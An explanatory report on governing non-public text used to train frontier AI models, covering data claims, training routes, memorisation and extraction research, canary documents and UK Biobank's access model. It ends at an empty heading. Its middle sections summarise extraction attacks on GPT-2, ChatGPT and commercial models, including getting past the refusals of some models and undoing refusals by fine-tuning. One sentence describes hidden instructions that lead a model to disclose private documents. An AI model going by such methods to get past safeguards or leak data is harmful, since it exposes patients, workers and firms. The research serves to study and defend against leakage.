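# Governing private and proprietary data supplied to train frontier AI models

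## What private training data is and who has a claim on it

Private training data, or non-public text, is text that its holders have not released to the public and that an AI company uses to train a model. It includes emails, chat logs, clinical notes, contracts and internal documents. Frontier models are the most capable large language models, which generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Their developers began by training on the public web, and now also want the text that firms, hospitals and public bodies keep on their own servers. These organisations often supply text about other people.

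Suppose a firm that does the billing for medical clinics has ten years of archived email. In one message, a clerk tells a clinic manager that a named patient has not paid for a course of physiotherapy, confirms the clinic's discount, and apologises for writing late, explaining that a colleague is off sick with depression. If the firm licenses the archive to a developer, it becomes the *contributor*, the organisation that supplies non-public text for training. The patient and the colleague, who neither wrote nor received the message, are *data subjects*, meaning people described in the text or identifiable from it.

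Others have a stake too. The clerk wrote the message, and ten years of the clerk's emails are a detailed record of how one person works. The clinic told the firm things it would not tell a competitor. The developer has paid for the archive and will spend far more on computing, so it wants to know that nobody can later force it to scrap the model. The model's eventual users would like a better billing assistant, but they might one day find the patient's name in an answer, and they would lose a tool they rely on if the developer had to withdraw it.

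Only the firm supplying the data and the AI developer negotiate the deal. Workplace messages already reach developers through such deals, often without the workers' knowledge, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026).

### Four claims on one message

Different people hold different kinds of claim to the same words in an archive, so there is no single answer to who owns it.

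The patient and the sick colleague have a privacy claim over information about them, no matter who typed it or whose server holds it. Much of the law here depends on *purpose limitation*, the rule that an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not freely reuse it for another. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contains this rule, but American federal law has no general equivalent for companies. The clinic passed on the patient's details to get a bill paid, and training a model is a different purpose. King and Saade (2026), in the Stanford policy brief *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, object to this kind of reuse because it takes information out of the context in which people disclosed it and removes their chance to refuse.

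Confidentiality protects the discount, which involves no data subject. The clinic and the firm agreed on the figure and expect each other to keep it private. It may also be a trade secret if it has value because competitors do not know it and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it from them. It loses that status once it becomes public.

Copyright protects the wording of the message but not the facts in it. In the United States and Britain, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write as part of their jobs, so the firm can license the clerk's email. That rule does not give the firm copyright in the clinic manager's replies, and an email archive contains many replies and attachments written by outsiders. The patient has no copyright in a sentence someone else wrote about an unpaid bill.

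Contracts add the duties the parties agreed to in the firm's agreement with the clinic, the clerk's terms of employment and the licence to the developer. A contract can be stricter than the general law, but it binds only the people who made it. If the developer promises never to try to identify patients, that promise does not bind a stranger who obtains the model.

A copyright licence from the firm does not address the patient's claim, and the patient's consent, if anyone asked for it, would not free the firm to disclose the clinic's discount. If the firm strips out the names and supplies de-identified data, altered so that under some stated legal standard nobody can reasonably link it to a person, the discount is still in the data. The privacy problem may remain too. EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, an excerpt from a WIRED story, quotes the general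 counsel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, doubting that anonymising "can fully get rid of privacy issues". A court ruling that training on copyrighted text is lawful would settle the copyright question but not the other three.

A firm would struggle to get consent from everyone whose private information is in its data, because one person's secrets can appear in other people's text, and no individual can consent or refuse for all of it. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. An employee shared his wife's social security number to set up insurance. She did not work there, so a consent form for staff would have missed her. In another example, Alice tells Bob something private. Deleting all of Alice's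 messages leaves the secret in Bob's reply, and deleting the whole conversation still leaves it in a second one, where Bob repeats it to somebody else without Alice taking part.

In Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*, the reporter Jules Roscoe describes an offer of $1,000 from Handshake, a recruitment platform that also supplies AI labs, for the complete paper trail behind a news story. Each set had to contain at least fifty documents, and the requested items included interview transcripts and source documents. Roscoe could have sold the notes, but much of their value comes from what other people said for a story.

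Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people produced for public use. Taken literally, that would rule out the billing archive and everything like it. Their argument is strongest for a model that anyone can query. It rests on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, in which people's expectations about information depend on its subject, sender, recipient and type, and on the terms under which it is shared. A public chatbot trained on the archive would completely change the recipients and the terms. An assistant that the firm runs for its own billing clerks would change them much less, and it is not obvious that the patient would object to it more than to the firm's existing search box.

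### Four routes into a model

A developer can use the archive in four ways, which differ a good deal in what the firm could take back later.

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, a program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions or more of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. Each email shifts the weights by a minute amount, on top of the shifts from everything else. The model therefore has no entry for the clerk's message that anyone could look up and delete, although it may have memorised the message, meaning that it retained the text closely enough to reproduce it.

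If the firm changes its mind, the developer can delete its copy of the archive and leave it out of the next model, but the existing model stays as it is. Retraining from scratch without the archive would remove its influence but require a whole new training run. Unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, costs less but only approximates that result. King and Saade conclude that data subjects have limited or no means of correction or deletion.

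After pre-training, fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller, chosen body of text to make the model good at one kind of work, such as chasing unpaid invoices. King and Saade point out that models are more likely to memorise data used late in training, which is when proprietary data tends to be used. However, withdrawing data is more practical after fine-tuning, because a developer that kept the pre-trained model can discard the fine-tuned version and go back. A careful contributor would write that into the contract. Going back becomes much harder once the developer has built further versions on top of the fine-tuned one.

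The newest route is the simulated workplace, where an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software, practises office work. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at start-ups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, describe its parts. An *environment* is a copy of the tools and files a worker would have, such as Excel or the workplace chat program Slack. A *task* tells the agent what to achieve, and a *grader*, usually automatic, scores the attempt. With the billing archive, the environment could be a mailbox holding the firm's real messages, the task could be to find every invoice that clinics disputed in March, and the grader could compare the agent's list with the one the staff drew up. The agent attempts the task many times, and the developer then adjusts the model's weights to make whatever the successful attempts had in common more likely. If every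 attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, the scores can't guide this adjustment.

Here the archive is mostly the setting in which the agent works. Training reinforces the agent's own actions, so less of the firm's text plausibly ends up in the weights. Some still can, because the record of an attempt can quote the emails, and Barber and Denain report that labs also use successful attempts as fine-tuning examples. The firm could ask the developer to delete the environment and the saved attempts, but the model would keep the skill it learned. The firm may also have to ask more than one developer, since vendors sell environments to several labs at once unless a buyer pays roughly four to five times as much for exclusivity. Some buyers use an environment only to test a finished model, which does not change the weights.

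Retrieval also does not change the model's weights. The emails stay in a searchable store. When a clerk asks a question, a program finds the relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to answer. If the firm deletes an email from the store, later answers cannot draw on it, though copies may survive in old answers and logs. Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, count retrieval among the designs that let owners keep control of their data while others use it. Owners keep that control only if they also decide who may query the store, because it holds the full text. King and Saade describe attackers who hide instructions in material that a model processes, causing it to disclose private documents from connected systems.

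### Why developers want it

The usual explanation for the demand for private data is that public text is running out. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with 2024 figures) forecasts that developers will be training on roughly the whole usable stock of public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate. Brokers who approach companies for their internal files describe public data as exhausted, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a WIRED investigation.

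Trask and Strahm reply that the world is nowhere near running out of data. Among models whose training data is known or estimated, the largest set they found was about 180 terabytes, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which would fit on a few dozen hard drives. They compare this with the roughly 180 zettabytes that the world has digitised. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so the ratio is a billion to one, a thousand times larger than the "million" in their title. Both work at OpenMined, which promotes the kind of controlled access to data they recommend, and they use the comparison to argue for a government programme to build it.

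The number should be heavily discounted because it matches a forecast from the market-research firm IDC of a different quantity, the data created or copied in a single year. IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* reports that people and machines created or copied 64.2 zettabytes in 2020 and forecasts 23% growth a year, which gives about 181 zettabytes for 2025. IDC found that less than 2% of the new data from 2020 was still in storage the following year. Much of the data was not text, and the fastest-growing category was readings from connected devices.

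Counting text alone gives a far smaller ratio. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed content platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps about the same. Together, that is about 67 times Behemoth's training set of 30 trillion tokens. They also estimate that only 10 to 40% of deduplicated text on the public web is worth training on. Applying that share here lowers the multiple to between 7 and 27, which is probably generous, because they expect social media text to be worse than web text. They add that using this text would gravely violate users' privacy and that it is split among rival owners. Company archives and clinical notes would add to these two pools, and could be better material. Trask and Strahm reasonably argue that organisations check such records because they depend on them.

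The use of simulated workplaces to train agents explains the demand for one firm's email better than volume does. Ten million messages of 200 tokens each make two billion tokens, less than a hundredth of one per cent of Behemoth's training set. Gizmodo, relaying a Forbes report, attributes the demand to agents, which need examples of how people get work done, and the public web has few of those. Barber and Denain's interviewees named office workflows as a major area of growth, and one complained that many cloned applications are buggy and useless, which makes real records attractive. Whether real records train better agents is less certain than the prices suggest. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) notes that no company has released tests comparing them with the alternatives.

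### Consent, control and remedy

Any arrangement for supplying non-public text has to answer three questions.

The parties in the billing example consented to different things. The firm signed a licence, the clinic agreed to a billing service, and the patient agreed to physiotherapy. The clerk may have accepted a staff handbook that lets the employer read work email, which is very different from agreeing to have a model trained on that email. Consent can also be broad, covering a whole class of future uses and leaving later decisions to a governing body. A great deal then depends on who sits on that body and whether it ever refuses a proposed use.

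Controlling access means controlling both the text and any model trained on it, since an organisation can guard the text closely while the model is shared outside. Trask and Strahm observe that an owner who shares a copy loses all say over how others use it and pass it on. The contributor therefore has to establish control before making a copy, or avoid making one.

The patient has no contract with the developer and may never have heard of the billing firm. To obtain a remedy, the patient would have to find out that the archive was used to train a model, identify someone who owed them a duty, and ask for something that person could deliver. The developer can pay compensation or delete its copy of the emails without changing the model. Destroying the model would eliminate the weights, but it would also take the tool away from every clinic that uses it.

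## Experiments on how training text comes back out of a model

The greatest risk to the patient in the billing example is that a model repeats the clerk's message to a stranger. Researchers have tested for this since at least 2018, either by planting text in training data or by probing finished models for text the researchers already had. A model trained on a passage many times may reproduce pages of it, but a passage that appears once in a very large training run usually affects the model too little for anyone to recover the words.

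### Why a model keeps exact words

A model can predict most of the clerk's message from general patterns of English and office email. No pattern predicts the digits of an invoice number, so training can reduce the error on them only by storing something about that particular number in the weights. One copy changes the weights very little, and training on later text partly reverses the change. Each further copy changes them in the same direction again.

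In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added a single sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a small network on the data, going over it repeatedly. When they supplied the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the network completed the number. It had only about 600,000 weights, far too few to store all the news, and they stopped training before it began to do worse on unfamiliar text. Training for too long, the usual explanation for memorisation, therefore does not cover this case.

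*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, in which a model's weights retain a piece of training text, from extraction, in which the model reproduces that text in its output. Memorisation is verbatim when the weights retain the text word for word. Membership inference only tries to judge, from the model's behaviour, whether a given text was in the training data.

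In the billing firm's case, extraction would reveal the message, including the patient's debt, the colleague's illness and the clinic's discount. Membership inference reveals no new text, because the tester must already have the message. It could still show the clinic that the firm had sold its correspondence, or show someone with a copy of a patient's letter which practice's records the letter came from. Ordinary users learn nothing from text that a model has memorised but never outputs, but the text stays in the weights, and someone with a better method could later extract it.

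*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026), a paper on models of electronic health records, restates the standard definition of extractable text. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contains a *k*-token string *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model produces *s* when it is given *p* and always picks the most likely next token. Short matches prove little because phrases like "please find attached" are common. Cooper gives the field's minimum as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. That minimum is sensible for showing that a model has copied a book, but it is too long for privacy because a name and a diagnosis can fit in four words.

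### Exposure

To test for a short secret, researchers plant one. They draw a code at random, put it into the training data, and afterwards have the model score every code they might have drawn. The planted code is called a canary, after the birds miners used to detect gas. Its rank is its place in the list, with the most probable code first, and Carlini and colleagues define its exposure as

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

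There are a billion possible nine-digit codes, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the true code ranks first, log₂ of its rank is zero, so the exposure is 29.9 bits, the highest possible. If it ranks 1,000th, log₂ of its rank is about 10, so the exposure is 19.9 bits.

A model that had never processed the code would rank it first one time in a billion and in the top thousand one time in a million. A rank of 1,000, or 19.9 bits, is therefore still very strong evidence that the code was in the training data. The figure also measures how much the model would help a thief, who would need 500 million guesses on average without the model and 1,000 with it.

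Exposure has to be interpreted alongside the number of candidates, which limits the maximum score. A four-digit PIN can never score above 13.3 bits, however thoroughly the model has memorised it. A high score also doesn't mean that the model will output the code in conversation. In one of the nine-digit experiments, the planted code ranked first overall, but it began with a 2 and the model's most likely first digit was 0, so a user who simply let the model continue would have got a different number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the ranking for such cases because it can detect slight increases in a code's probability even when the model never outputs the code.

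Carlini and colleagues also ran the test on Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in email, which was trained on the messages of millions of users. They planted random phrases between one and 10,000 times in a training set of over a billion sequences. A phrase planted once had negligible exposure. At 10,000 copies, exposure reached about 10 bits, which made the phrase about 1,000 times more likely than a random alternative but still far from recoverable. By contrast, a translation model trained on only 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a planted number after four insertions. Carlini and colleagues attributed Smart Compose's low exposure to the quantity of data, because the model trained on each planted phrase fewer times than a model that makes many passes over its data. *Hubble* (2025) calls this effect dilution and tests it directly by inserting the same texts into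 training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens.

### The attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was the first well-known model subjected to a large extraction attack. In a study published in 2021, Carlini and a different group recovered hundreds of passages of its training text word for word, including one person's name, address and phone number. Some passages each appeared on only one web page, which troubled people who had assumed that only widely copied text was at risk, though the strongest example, an 87-character string, appeared ten times on its page.

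In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries. Training ChatGPT to behave as an assistant had mostly hidden the memorised text without removing it. The models tested are now outdated, but the results established that commercial models hold verbatim training text. Later work has mostly been about how much they hold.

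### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much a model can memorise. A model may produce a correct sentence without having stored it, because it has learned the language or the arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn, so anything the models learned had to be memorised. As the researchers increased the amount of data, the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text memorised until they reached this capacity, then began replacing specific details with general patterns.

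One model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7,000 gigabytes of text. At 3.6 bits each, its parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. If that capacity were spread evenly over the training text, a 200-token email would get less than half a bit. Models don't memorise evenly, however, so this average is a poor guide to how much of any one email a model has memorised.

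If the same model were fine-tuned on an email archive of two billion tokens, it would have room for at most about 14 bits per token, and a good model needs only a few bits to encode a token of ordinary prose. The actual room would be smaller because pre-training has already used much of the space. The 3.6-bit estimate is also uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in a different family of models. Even at 0.8 bits, there would be room for 3 bits per token, so limited capacity does not protect the contributor of fine-tuning data.

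### Membership inference

In the strongest membership tests, the tester trains many *reference models*, some with the text in question and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. This takes so much computing power that most researchers had used less demanding tests. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models, each with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on public web text for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025).

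The test's score, AUC, is the probability that it rates a random training text above a random outside text. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. For models that made one pass over their data, with the amount of data matched to the model's size by a standard rule, the best AUC was 0.699, and the largest model's was 0.553. The AUC was 0.753 for a model that made one pass over about a million texts, when the rule called for about seven million. Repeated passes also raised the AUC. It was 0.744 for a model that made two passes over half the data, compared with 0.620 for one pass over all of it, and 0.797 for another model that made ten passes.

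Of the 1,000 texts that the test flagged most confidently, 713 had been in the training data and 287 had not, an error rate that makes the test weak evidence in court. None of the 713 could practically be extracted, since even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So a test can detect that a text was in a model's training data even when the text can't practically be extracted.

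Some earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8 from tests that need little compute. Hayes and colleagues point out that these studies compared text from before a model's training cut-off with text from after it. Newer text differs in topics and vocabulary, so a test can tell the two groups apart without detecting training at all. A company that compares its old emails with its recent ones would have the same problem. The models Hayes and colleagues trained are small by current standards, but Morris and colleagues expect larger ones to be no easier to test, because most modern models train on too much data for a test to tell reliably whether an average text was included.

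### Whole books from some models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so researchers can read off the probability it gives to every token. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues did this for 14 models and 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They moved through each book in small steps, each time giving the model 50 tokens and computing the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a 90% chance would reach only 0.5%.

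Most of the models had memorised very little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a pirated collection in its training data. Yet it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, and 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lay in passages that the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, the share was 0.38%. Memorisation varied so much between books that neither the 0.6% average nor the Harry Potter result is representative on its own.

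As a control, the work tested books published after the models' training ended. Leaving aside copyright notices and famous quotations, the highest probability for these books was about thirteen orders of magnitude below the threshold. With up to 800 tokens of lead-in, more passages became extractable, though many never did. The 8-billion-parameter version of the model had memorised much less than the larger version.

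Developers of commercial services train their models to refuse some requests and surround them with filters. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such services in August and September 2025. Its best runs recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers had to attack the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 but not those of Gemini and Grok, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Across eleven books still in copyright, most runs recovered 10% or less.

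Some larger claims don't hold up. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuned commercial models, reported that the models could reproduce up to 85 or 90% of a book. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, of hundreds of words, are real, but argues that the headline figure is invalid. The figure counts any run of five matching words, pools matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and relies on prompts that contain a detailed summary of the excerpt. The paper also has no control to show how a model that never trained on the book would score. A contributor who hears that a model has "memorised" its files should first ask for such a control.

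### Clinical notes

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the billing archive. The team continued training Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices. The notes came to about a billion tokens, and the model went over them three times. The team then tested what people with different amounts of information about a patient could extract from the model.

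When the model was given only public facts, such as the patient's age, gender and occupation, 4.8% of the text it generated matched the patient's record, and the diagnoses were no better than chance. When it was given the patient's name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice location, 95.9% of the notes it generated contained at least one run of 30 tokens copied from that patient's own record. An appointment reminder includes these details, and the billing firm has them for every patient.

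Another test measured whether the model revealed diagnoses in any wording. When its output mentioned abortion, the AUC for distinguishing patients who had had one from those who had not was 0.91. For HIV, the AUC was 0.82. The output mentioned each condition only about a third of the time. For similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, the AUC was lower by 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. Training on the patients' notes explains that difference, and the rest is what anyone might infer without them.

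Much of the memorised text was harmless. About 36% of the memorised tokens were template phrases, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have, and 45% of the memorised passages also appeared in other patients' notes. But doctors often copy an old note into a new one, and 37.5% of the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes.

Ronaghi and colleagues chose conditions that favored leaks. They left names in, selected only patients with a sensitive diagnosis, and tested the model before it had been trained to act as an assistant. They present the result as proof that such leakage can happen and make no claim about how common it is. Removing names first would probably help, though the practice, job and family history can still identify a patient.

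Models trained on coded records, with no free text, have leaked much less. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on hospital billing and laboratory codes. Prompting it with a patient's age alone revealed little. With the first 50 codes of a patient's record, the AUC for sensitive diagnoses rose to between 0.72 and 0.75, but some of that reflects ordinary medical inference, such as predicting HIV from a very low count of certain immune cells. A membership test found no significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) likewise found no reliable reconstruction of patients in another such model, though the model weakly retained randomly assigned labels that the researchers had planted.

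### From a bestseller to an office memo

The Harry Potter results don't apply directly to a company's files. Fans, reviewers and pirates have copied passages of that book all over the internet, so they appear many times in web training data. A memo kept in one folder is more like *Sandman Slim*, or the single planted phrase in Smart Compose. If a developer includes it once in a pre-training run of trillions of tokens, nobody is likely to get it back word for word.

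An email archive, though, is full of repetition. If a message draws 20 replies and each reply quotes the whole thread, the original appears 21 times. If ten people were on the thread and the firm supplies all ten mailboxes, the archive holds 210 copies. The longest threads are often disputes, complaints and disciplinary matters, so sensitive messages may well be repeated the most. Copied clinical notes had the same effect in the family practices.

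The likely attackers also differ. A stranger trying to extract a private memo doesn't know how it starts, but a former employee, a rival's new recruit or the clinic manager may already have half the thread, and both the book and the clinical experiments found that more context brings out more text. A company can also leak data to its own staff. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes an employee who isn't allowed to open certain files but can extract their contents from a model that the company fine-tuned on all its data.

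None of these experiments used a frontier-sized model trained on a complete company archive. In the closest one, which is old, Carlini and colleagues extracted credit card numbers from a small model trained on the Enron emails. On the evidence so far, a memo that appears once in a huge pre-training run is at low risk of extraction, while a long thread in a fine-tuning set that the model goes over several times is at serious risk. Contributors should worry more about which stage of training will use their data than about how much they hand over.

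### Removing duplicates and filtering output

Because repetition drives memorisation, one remedy is to delete repeated text before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that models trained on deduplicated web text memorised about ten times less. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed the benefit for sequences that appeared up to about 100 times, but found none for sequences repeated more often, probably because deduplication misses some near-copies.

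Near-copies are a particular problem in email, where each reply may add quotation marks, break lines differently or cut a signature. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that near-copies are common and, like exact copies, contribute to memorisation. In one large public dataset, a tenth of the sequences with 32 exact copies had more than 32 further near-copies. An email archive therefore needs cleaning that recognises threads and keeps each message only once, wherever it was quoted. This would still miss a secret that a recipient later repeated in their own words. As a complementary step, *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) proposes predicting which passages a model would memorise, so that people can review or remove them before training begins.

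Developers can also block memorised text with an output filter, which compares what the model is about to show with a list of protected text and stops any match. The filter's operator must keep a copy of the private text, or some fingerprint of it, for as long as the service runs. A filter that checks only for exact matches can also miss near copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that the model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with up to five small edits.

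Filters and refusals make an attack harder. GPT-4.1, for example, stopped after one chapter. But they protect the service and leave the weights unchanged, so the filter is gone if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Fine-tuning can also undo refusals. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public service and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Differential privacy protects the weights themselves by limiting how much any one piece of data can change the model during training. It was the only measure that eliminated the effect for Carlini and colleagues, though it reduced the model's quality somewhat. Whether the weights are protected also matters legally, because European regulators consider how likely extraction is when they decide whether a model still counts as personal data.

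### Planting marked documents

A firm that contributes data can run the canary test itself. Before it shares an archive, or in case someone takes it, the firm adds some plausible but fictitious documents, each containing a randomly drawn code. It records these codes, the date and some unused codes from the same draw, and deposits the record with a third party. If it later suspects that a model was trained on the archive, it checks whether the model assigns higher probabilities to the planted codes than to the unused ones.

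Ranking a planted code against unused ones gives better evidence than a membership test on real emails, because the odds of a false alarm are known. If the model never trained on the document, the planted code is no more likely than any other to come first, so against 999 unused codes it would do so by luck one time in a thousand. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that newer tests pool weak signals by judging a whole dataset at once. If the firm plants 100 documents and compares each code with one unused code, a model that never trained on them would favour the planted code about 50 times by chance. It would favour the planted code at least 65 times in fewer than one in 500 such trials.

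The codes must stay secret, since a leaked list could reach the model another way. The tester must also switch off web search and retrieval, which can put a document into an answer even if the model never trained on it. Finally, the tester needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold, as Ahmed and colleagues found with the four they tested. Without them, the firm can only check whether the model outputs a code outright, and it will never output most of them.

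A positive result shows that the document reached the training data, but not who put it there. It might have been a licensee breaking its terms, a hacker, or an employee who pasted it into a chatbot. Putting different codes in each recipient's copy of the archive would narrow down the source. A negative result is very weak evidence that the document wasn't used, because a single canary leaves almost no signal in a large pre-training run. Many different canaries work better than one repeated often, because a careful developer's deduplication would remove the extra copies.

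*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes making canaries part of regulation. Producers of sensitive data would insert random strings into it and register them with an authority. The authority would share the strings with developers in confidence, and developers would have to scan their training data and exclude anything that contained one. The scheme is mainly meant to keep hazardous material, such as text useful for making weapons, out of models, but the paper notes that it could also protect private data. The paper also proposes requiring developers above a certain size to disclose their datasets to an outside evaluator, and data vendors to verify their customers' identities.

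Registration makes canaries much more useful against carelessness, because an honest developer can exclude the billing archive before training and nobody has to prove anything afterwards. It makes them less useful against bad faith, because a developer that knows the strings can delete them and train on the surrounding text. Canaries also give no protection to a passage that someone copies out of a marked document without the string. A contributor could register some canaries and keep the rest secret, so that a developer that deleted the registered ones would still have trained on the others.

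## UK Biobank: broad consent with controlled access

Canaries can help a contributor detect misuse of an archive, but the contributor still has to decide who may use it. UK Biobank, a British charity, has been making such decisions since 2012. It holds questionnaire answers, blood samples, scans and health records from half a million volunteers, and gives approved researchers around the world access to them. The volunteers consented once, in general terms, and committees have since decided who gets access. In April 2026, sellers in China advertised some of the data on a shopping site. UK Biobank's (2026) oversight report, published that June, describes in unusual detail how the arrangement works and where it failed.

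### What the volunteers agreed to

Between 2006 and 2010, each volunteer went to an assessment centre, answered questions about their health and habits, had measurements and samples taken, and signed a consent form on a screen. UK Biobank's *Consent Form* describes the purpose as supporting "a diverse range of research" into preventing, diagnosing and treating illness. UK Biobank tells participants that they agreed to let it follow their medical records for many years, store their samples and information, and allow researchers to use all of it in anonymised form. They did not choose which studies would use it. Any researcher, at a university or a company, in Britain or abroad, may apply for access on the same terms for health-related research in the public interest.

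UK Biobank holds participants' identifying details in encrypted form, and few of its staff can access them. Before releasing data, it removes names, dates of birth, health service numbers and rare occupations, blurs the faces in brain scans, and replaces home addresses with areas of at least one square kilometre. Each participant appears under a code that only UK Biobank can link back to a person. UK Biobank also withholds unedited free text, such as doctors' notes, because the text might identify someone. Free text is the part of a medical record most like what AI developers want from private archives.

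### How a researcher gets access

An institution must first show a record of genuine health research and operate from a country not under British, American or EU sanctions. UK Biobank's staff check each researcher's background. Applicants describe their study, state which tier of data they need, and confirm that the work is health-related and in the public interest. Ethicists at the Ethox Centre in Oxford review the applications. The Access Committee, led by members of UK Biobank's board, refers some applications to an ethics committee or a panel of participants.

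Researchers using UK Biobank do not need their own approval from a research ethics committee. A regional committee approved UK Biobank as a whole in April 2021, and that approval covers the studies UK Biobank admits, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026).

The institution then signs a Material Transfer Agreement, a non-negotiable contract that usually runs for three years. The institution may use the data only for the approved study. It must keep the data secure, not sell it or pass it on, and delete it at the end. UK Biobank may audit the deletion. Three years of access has cost between £3,000 and £9,000, depending on which of three tiers of data the institution uses, plus computing charges. Researchers report every year, publish their findings, and return their results so that others can use them. Staff compare the publications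 with the approved application and check that the authors include the people registered on the project.

The weakest step is the purpose test, because it begins with the applicant's own assurance. *The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (2026), by the British medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, complains that the application form requires too little information.

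### Agreeing to studies that nobody could list

The practical case for broad consent is strong. In 2006 nobody could have listed the studies that researchers would want to run in 2026. For example, funders did not pay to sequence all half a million genomes until 2019. By mid-2024 researchers had received data for more than 4,000 projects, and a volunteer who had to approve each one would have received a request almost every day. Open terms also bring in money. In *The advantages of UK Biobank's open access strategy for health research*, Conroy, Sellors and colleagues (2019) argue that wide access has encouraged public and private investment in improving the resource. They worked for UK Biobank, but the sequencing supports their claim, since four companies helped to pay for it.

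One objection to broad consent is that people cannot give informed agreement to uses of their data they know nothing about. A volunteer in 2007 could have imagined a scientist studying heart disease, but could hardly have imagined a company training a neural network on every participant's records. Other people also decide, after volunteers have consented, what counts as "health-related" and "in the public interest".

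Defenders of broad consent reply that the volunteers consented to a system of decision-making, and that continuing oversight provides judgement that a consent form cannot. This is a good reply if the overseers sometimes refuse access, notice when researchers break the rules, and are held accountable for their mistakes.

Insurance was the hardest test of their judgement about purpose. In November 2023 The Observer reported that UK Biobank had several times given data to companies serving the insurance industry, including for tools that predict a person's risk of chronic disease. Before recruitment began, UK Biobank had told the public that insurers would not get any data, even anonymised. UK Biobank replied that volunteers had received revised information when they enrolled, and that the projects were health-related research. That is probably right under the wording of the consent form. But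 a volunteer who remembered the earlier promise could not hold UK Biobank to it, and the committee that interpreted the form was part of UK Biobank itself.

The Access Committee's refusal rate is harder to establish because the oversight report does not include the number of rejected applications.

UK Biobank can feasibly ask its volunteers again, at least about large changes. After the sale listings, it contacted about 425,000 people within ten days, roughly 313,000 by email and the rest by post, and its oversight committee thought that was too slow. An email asking whether companies may train AI models on their records would be no harder to send. Many people wouldn't answer, though, and UK Biobank would have to decide in advance how to treat those who didn't.

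### From sending files to a secure platform

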